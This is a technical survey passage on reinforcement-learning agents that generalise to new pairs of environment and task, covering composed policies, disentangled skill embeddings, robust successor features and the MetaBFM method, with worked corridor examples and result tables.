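A designer can separate the environment from the task by giving the agent one embedding, or list of numbers, for each. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used this design in *Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments* to handle pairs of environment and task that the agent had never encountered together.

Their agent learns $K$ basic scoring functions, which all pairs share. Function $k$ gives action $a$ in state $s$ a score $x_k(s,a)$. A small network takes the two embeddings and outputs a weight $\alpha_k$ for each function, and the policy favours actions with a high weighted total:

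$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(\sum_k\alpha_k(e_{\text{env}},e_{\text{task}})\,x_k(s,a)\right).$$

Separate embeddings don't guarantee that the agent will combine them correctly. In the corridor, suppose the environment embedding is +1 for normal controls and −1 for reversed ones, and the task embedding is +1 for cell 5 and −1 for cell 1. The correct rule is to press "right" when the product of the two is positive. If the agent trains on every pair except reversed controls with cell 1, the rule "press right if the sum is greater than 1" fits all three training pairs but gives "left" for the missing one, where "right" is correct. The agent needs enough training pairs to rule out such shortcuts.

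Hu and colleagues add two training losses to discourage the network from treating each pair as a unit. From the scores $x_t$ at each step, the agent has to identify the environment by its embedding:

$$P(\text{env}\mid x_t)\propto\exp\left(g(x_t)^\top e_{\text{env}}\right),$$

where $g$ is a small learned network. The loss is $-\sum_t\log P(\text{env}\mid x_t)$, and the other loss does the same for the task. Each embedding therefore has to be a recognisable signature of its own environment or task, whatever the agent meets it with.

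The main test used 20 mazes and 20 tasks. Each task was to collect two of five coloured treasures in a given order, such as red and then blue. Of the 400 pairs, 144 were for training. The agents learned mostly by imitating an expert, and they were told which maze and task they had. Their average success rates were:

| Agent | Training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A module for each maze and each task | 50.9% | 30.4% |
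| Composed policy without the maze embedding | 64.1% | 41.5% |
| Ordinary network with both embeddings | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| Composed policy with both embeddings | 83.3% | 82.1% |

The ordinary network also trained with the two extra losses, and it lost only 2.9 points on new pairs. Much of the transfer therefore seems to come from having two well-trained embeddings, while composing the policy seems mainly to improve performance on training and new pairs alike. A version of successor features scored 0% even on the training pairs. This suggests a problem with adapting the method to imitation, so the result doesn't show how well successor features transfer.

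The maze embedding mattered most when the agent could see little of the maze. When the agent's view was reduced from nine cells to the one it stood on, the composed policy succeeded on 76.8% of new maze-task pairs, compared with 6.1% for the version without the maze embedding. In a smaller test with 10 mazes and 10 tasks, adding training pairs helped less once the agent had seen about 40% of the pairs. Further training with rewards raised the composed policy's success on new pairs to 96.16%.

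The results were much weaker when the maze or the task was new. Hu and colleagues trained an agent on 10 mazes and 10 tasks, then froze everything except the embeddings and had the agent learn new embeddings from a few demonstrations. It succeeded 50.5% of the time on familiar tasks in new mazes, 21.5% on new tasks in familiar mazes, and 13.5% when both were new. The ordinary network scored 20.7% on new tasks, so composing the policy hardly helped with them.

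The new tasks used the same five colours in new orders. The agent stored each task as a single entry in a table, so its entries for "red, then blue" and "blue, then green" did not give it one for "blue, then red". An agent that reads instructions could in principle reuse the same words for the new tasks.

### Embeddings as ranges of possibilities

*Disentangled Skill Embeddings for Reinforcement Learning* (Petangoda et al., 2019) also uses two embeddings, but learns a probability distribution for each instead of a single point. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z,g)$ takes a sample $z$ from the distribution for the current dynamics and a sample $g$ from the one for the current goal. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving these distributions away from a fixed prior.

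Because the policy trains on a range of $g$ values, points between the learned distributions can also be useful. Petangoda and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart at three positions, with three cart masses. When they moved $g$ gradually from the value for one position to the value for another, the balancing position moved in order. The agent could also learn embeddings for a new mass and position that lay between the old ones.

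They then trained the agent on six of the nine combinations and tested it on the other three, or trained it on four and tested it on the other five. For each test combination, the agent started with the embeddings it had already learned for that mass and that position, and trained further. It sometimes solved the task immediately, whereas an agent learning a single combination from scratch needed about 10,000 attempts.

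A similar test used a robot arm with three possible lengths and three hidden targets. On combinations missing from training, the agent's average reward was −21.96, compared with −24.29 for an agent with one embedding per combination. The reported spreads were 2.20 and 1.50, so the advantage is modest. The two designs performed about equally when no combination was missing, which makes sense because an agent that has practised every combination does not need to recombine anything.

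In both studies, the agent received an index identifying the current dynamics and goal. Neither study tested whether an agent could infer them from transitions and rewards.

### Successor features with changing dynamics

Successor features let an agent replace the reward, but they go out of date when the dynamics change. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend them by treating the dynamics in the same way as the reward, as a weighted sum of known features:

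$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\varphi(s,a,s')^\top p.$$

In the corridor, the two features could be the transition tables for normal and reversed controls. Then $p=(1,0)$ gives normal controls, $(0,1)$ gives reversed controls, and $(0.7,0.3)$ gives controls that reverse on 30% of steps.

For each known policy, the agent learns a table $\tau$ with a row for each dynamics feature and a column for each reward feature. The estimated value of an action is

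$$Q(s,a)=p^\top\tau(s,a,z,q)\,w,$$

where $p$ and $w$ are the current dynamics and reward weights, and $q$ and $z$ are the ones for which the known policy is best. As with ordinary successor features, the agent compares its known policies and takes the action with the highest score.

If $p$ differs from $q$, the formula applies the new dynamics to the next step only and the old dynamics to every step after that. This can still work well. Suppose the agent knows "always right" under normal controls, the controls are then reversed, and the reward is still in cell 5. In cell 3, pressing "left" leads to cell 4, which was worth 9 under the old dynamics, so pressing "left" scores 8.1. Pressing "right" leads to cell 2 and scores 6.561. The agent presses "left", repeats the comparison in the next cell, and reaches cell 5 by the shortest route.

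It can also fail completely. Suppose a door between cells 4 and 5 has closed, cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and cell 1 gives 0.2. An agent that learned the policies "always right" and "always left" while the door was open walks from cell 3 to cell 4. There it values pushing against the door at $0.9\times9=8.1$, because it expects the door to be open from the next step on. It stays in cell 4 forever and earns 0, though it could have earned 1.62 by walking from cell 3 to cell 1. Learning another policy with the door closed wouldn't help, because the agent would still choose the action with the false score of 8.1.

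Nikulski and colleagues' theorem includes this error. Its bound on the agent's loss has a term that depends on the known policy whose dynamics differ most from the current ones, so a single outdated policy can make the bound useless. With a discount of 0.9 and features and weights of size 1, a change that affects more than about 0.3% of the next-state probabilities pushes this term above 10, the most any agent could lose in the corridor. The theorem therefore identifies the source of the error but rarely gives a useful limit on it. A designer can reduce the error by comparing only policies for dynamics close to the current ones, and the training procedure samples its policies from around the current task.

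The experiment used a grid of three by four squares with one blocked, one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. Each step carried a penalty, and the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Nikulski and colleagues trained on four environments, which combined a 65% or 95% chance of moving as intended with a penalty of 0.02 or 0.2. They tested on 620 settings that covered the range between these values.

| Agent | Mean error in action values | Squares with the best action |
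|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features, no dynamics input | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust version, trained with varied costs only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust version, trained with varied slipping only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The version without a dynamics input was most accurate when the chance of moving as intended was just under 80%, close to the average of its training environments. It had learned one compromise for all of them. The agent in the last row had the largest error in values but the second-best policy, so this error can be a poor guide to behavior.

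The test was easy in an important way because the agents did not have to infer anything. Nikulski and colleagues gave them all the true reward weights, and gave the robust versions the true dynamics weights as well. They also ran a test where the agents estimated the weights from their first steps in a new environment, and report that the robust version adapted quickly in every environment, but they still supplied the features. The grid was also so small that a difference of 6.9 percentage points is less than one square per setting.

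### Learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to infer hidden dynamics and goals from experience. The agent gets several episodes in a row with the same dynamics and goal, remembers earlier episodes, and tries to maximise its total reward over all of them. Then it faces a new combination. Over many such trials, it learns which exploratory actions are worth taking.

In the corridor with two possible control settings and two possible goals, the best agent keeps pressing "right" until it reaches an end, then goes to the other end if it finds no reward. Its average return in the first episode is 6.71, the same as when only the goal was unknown, because the first press, which reveals the control setting, also moves it towards one of the ends. In each later episode, it already knows the control setting and the goal, and its return is 8.1.

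This efficiency depends on what the agent learned to expect during training. If the reward has always been in cell 1 or cell 5 and now moves to cell 2, the agent may walk through cell 2, collect a single reward and continue to cell 1, because it had no reason to return to cell 2 during training.

By contrast, behaviour foundation models prepare for a wide range of rewards, but the usual procedure fits the task vector to labelled samples that someone supplies in advance. Grigsby and colleagues build on OptiBFM, an earlier method that instead fits the vector during the test, from rewards the agent collects itself.

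Their version keeps a probability distribution over task vectors and updates it by Bayesian linear regression. At each step, the agent draws one vector from this distribution and follows the policy for it, a method called Thompson sampling. Suppose there is one feature per corridor cell, and both the prior and the assumed noise have a variance of 1. After one visit to cell 5 that earns 1, the estimated reward there is 0.5 with a variance of 0.5. After nine such visits, it is 0.9 with a variance of 0.1. An unvisited cell keeps an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1, so the agent will sometimes draw a high value for it and visit it.

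### Crossing environments with rewards in ColorGrid

With online inference, the two approaches can be compared under the same conditions. Grigsby and colleagues did this in ColorGrid, a square grid where each cell has a hidden reward and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. A hidden rearrangement scrambles the positions the agent sees. Movement within a cell looks smooth, but when the agent crosses into the next cell, its apparent position jumps to an unrelated location. Each rearrangement is a different environment, and the agent has to learn which apparent cells are neighbours.

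In the main comparison, which used a grid of 81 cells, Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of training environments and the number of training reward functions separately. They trained agents on every combination of environment and reward function, then tested them over six episodes on both familiar and new environments and reward functions. This design can show whether an agent's training lacks variety in environments or in reward functions.

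The meta-reinforcement learning agent improved when trained on more environments or more rewards, but it needed many of both to do as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. It overfitted to the training rewards when there were few of them.

The behaviour foundation model, the better of FB and TD-JEPA, adapted to unseen rewards in a single environment. It didn't need more training rewards because its training didn't use them. But its performance collapsed once training included several environments.

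The comparison slightly disadvantaged meta-reinforcement learning because both kinds of agent learned from recordings of random movement. In a smaller grid, the meta-learning agent did substantially better when it collected its own data. This disadvantage affects the size of the gap between the two, but it doesn't explain the collapse.

The collapse happens because a policy that can't identify its environment has to act on an average of the possible ones. If half the corridor data has normal controls and half has reversed ones, "left" and "right" each appear to lead to either neighbour half the time. Even if the agent has learned that the reward is in cell 5, both actions get the same score in cell 3, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

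### Learning to recognise the environment

Grigsby and colleagues fix this with latent context learning. A sequence model reads the states and actions so far and outputs a list of numbers, the context, which the agent appends to its description of the current state. The behaviour foundation model then trains on these extended states as usual. Two corridors with different controls now have different extended states, so the model no longer averages over them.

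The context model is trained to help predict which action the agent took between two moments, and to help predict the next moment's features from the current ones and the action. If the corridor agent moves from cell 3 to cell 2, the action was "left" under normal controls and "right" under reversed ones. Predicting the action correctly requires knowing the controls, so training pushes this information into the context. Actions enter the model with a delay of two steps so that it can't copy the answer from its input.

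The context model receives no rewards, so the environment's description comes from transitions and the task vector from rewards, as the rule requires. The separation may not be perfect, because the agent's actions depend on its goal, and a model that takes those actions as input could encode information about the goal.

In ColorGrid, the context restored TD-JEPA's ability to adapt, and results on new combinations improved with more training combinations. Pretraining the context model on the largest dataset helped when the agent had few combinations to learn from, but training everything together worked about as well when it had many.

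A harder test used a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded human movements while wind and gravity varied. These are the average errors in the positions of its joints, in a unit that the study doesn't state:

| Training | Familiar dynamics | Unfamiliar dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied wind and gravity, with context | 121.5 | 145.9 |

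Variation raised the error on familiar dynamics by 15.5, and the context removed 11.2 (72%) of that increase. Without the context, the robot sometimes lost its balance while getting up because it braced against a wind that wasn't there. On unfamiliar dynamics, most of the improvement came from the variation, and recognising the environment through the context added only a little.

### Combining the two approaches

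The full method, MetaBFM, trains one policy that can act either as a meta-reinforcement learning agent or as a behaviour foundation model. It has two critics. $Q_{\text{SF}}$ uses successor features to score actions for a task vector, without any training rewards. $Q_R$ learns from a mixture of the training rewards and a curiosity bonus. The bonus pays the agent for reaching states it hasn't yet visited in the current trial and for finding transitions that the context model predicted badly. The policy maximises

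$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{SF}}+\alpha\,Q_R,$$

and a second number, $\beta$, sets the share of training rewards in $Q_R$. During training, both numbers vary at random and the policy receives them as inputs, so a user can set them afterwards:

| α | β | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Follows the policy for its current estimate of the task vector |
| 1 | 0 | Explores |
| 1 | 1 | Follows rewards as in ordinary meta-reinforcement learning |

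The curiosity bonus also helps with data coverage, because a behavior foundation model that collects its own data tends to settle into a narrow range of behavior. In standard control tasks, models that collected their own data did much worse than models trained on a prepared dataset. Exploring also helps at test time: when rewards in ColorGrid were sparse, an agent that explored for a few episodes before pursuing its estimated task did better than one that pursued its estimate from the start.

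Grigsby and colleagues first tried to use the known rewards to improve the foundation model directly, for example by training its features to predict them. The features predicted rewards better, but the effect on the agent's performance was mixed, so the method keeps a separate critic for the known rewards.

In Wind, the training goals covered three quarters of a circle, and the test included goals in the missing quarter. On goals like those in training, MetaBFM in reward-following mode nearly matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. On goals in the missing quarter, MetaBFM did significantly better than the ordinary method when it used its estimated task vector. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training trials had lasted only three.

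The next test changed the goal more radically. A simulated walker trained in 10,000 different bodies, but was rewarded only for walking forward. In new bodies, reward-following mode again did about as well as ordinary meta-reinforcement learning at walking forward, and estimating the task vector did noticeably worse. The order reversed when the goal was walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. The ordinary agent failed to respond to these new rewards, while MetaBFM's estimates kept improving well beyond the two episodes of a training trial.

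These are the best results here for an agent that must identify both a new environment and a new kind of goal from its own experience. Grigsby and colleagues present them as curves averaged over at least three training runs, so the pattern is clearer than the exact size of the gains.

### Where the combined method fails

The largest test used MetaWorld, a set of 50 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks. On the five held-out tasks, its success rate stayed near zero, whether it followed rewards or estimated the task vector. Changing the assumed noise in the estimates, which affects how soon the agent commits to a goal, did not help.

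Grigsby and colleagues then replaced the jobs with a simpler goal, moving the gripper to a hidden point, in all 50 settings. The estimates worked and improved over many episodes, while the other two modes stayed near chance. But the points were chosen from places the agent had reached while exploring, so that its data would cover the required behavior. The two tests suggest that the agent can apply movements it has already made to a new goal, but can't produce a skill it never came across while exploring. All the MetaWorld results come from a single training run.

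Speed is another limit, since an agent that needs 20 or 30 episodes to work out its goal may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a kitchen. The rewards in Wind and in the gripper test also rose steadily as the agent approached the goal, which gave it much more information per step than a reward that comes only on success.

Finally, the designer has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Reward-following mode is better for goals like those in training, and the estimated task vector is better for new kinds of goal, but an agent in a new situation isn't told which kind of goal it has. Grigsby and colleagues tried a few fixed settings and left an automatic rule for choosing them to later work. A designer could run a few episodes in each mode and keep the better one. The comparison would have to last long enough for the slower mode to catch up, since the task vector estimates may still be poor when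 reward-following mode has reached its best performance.
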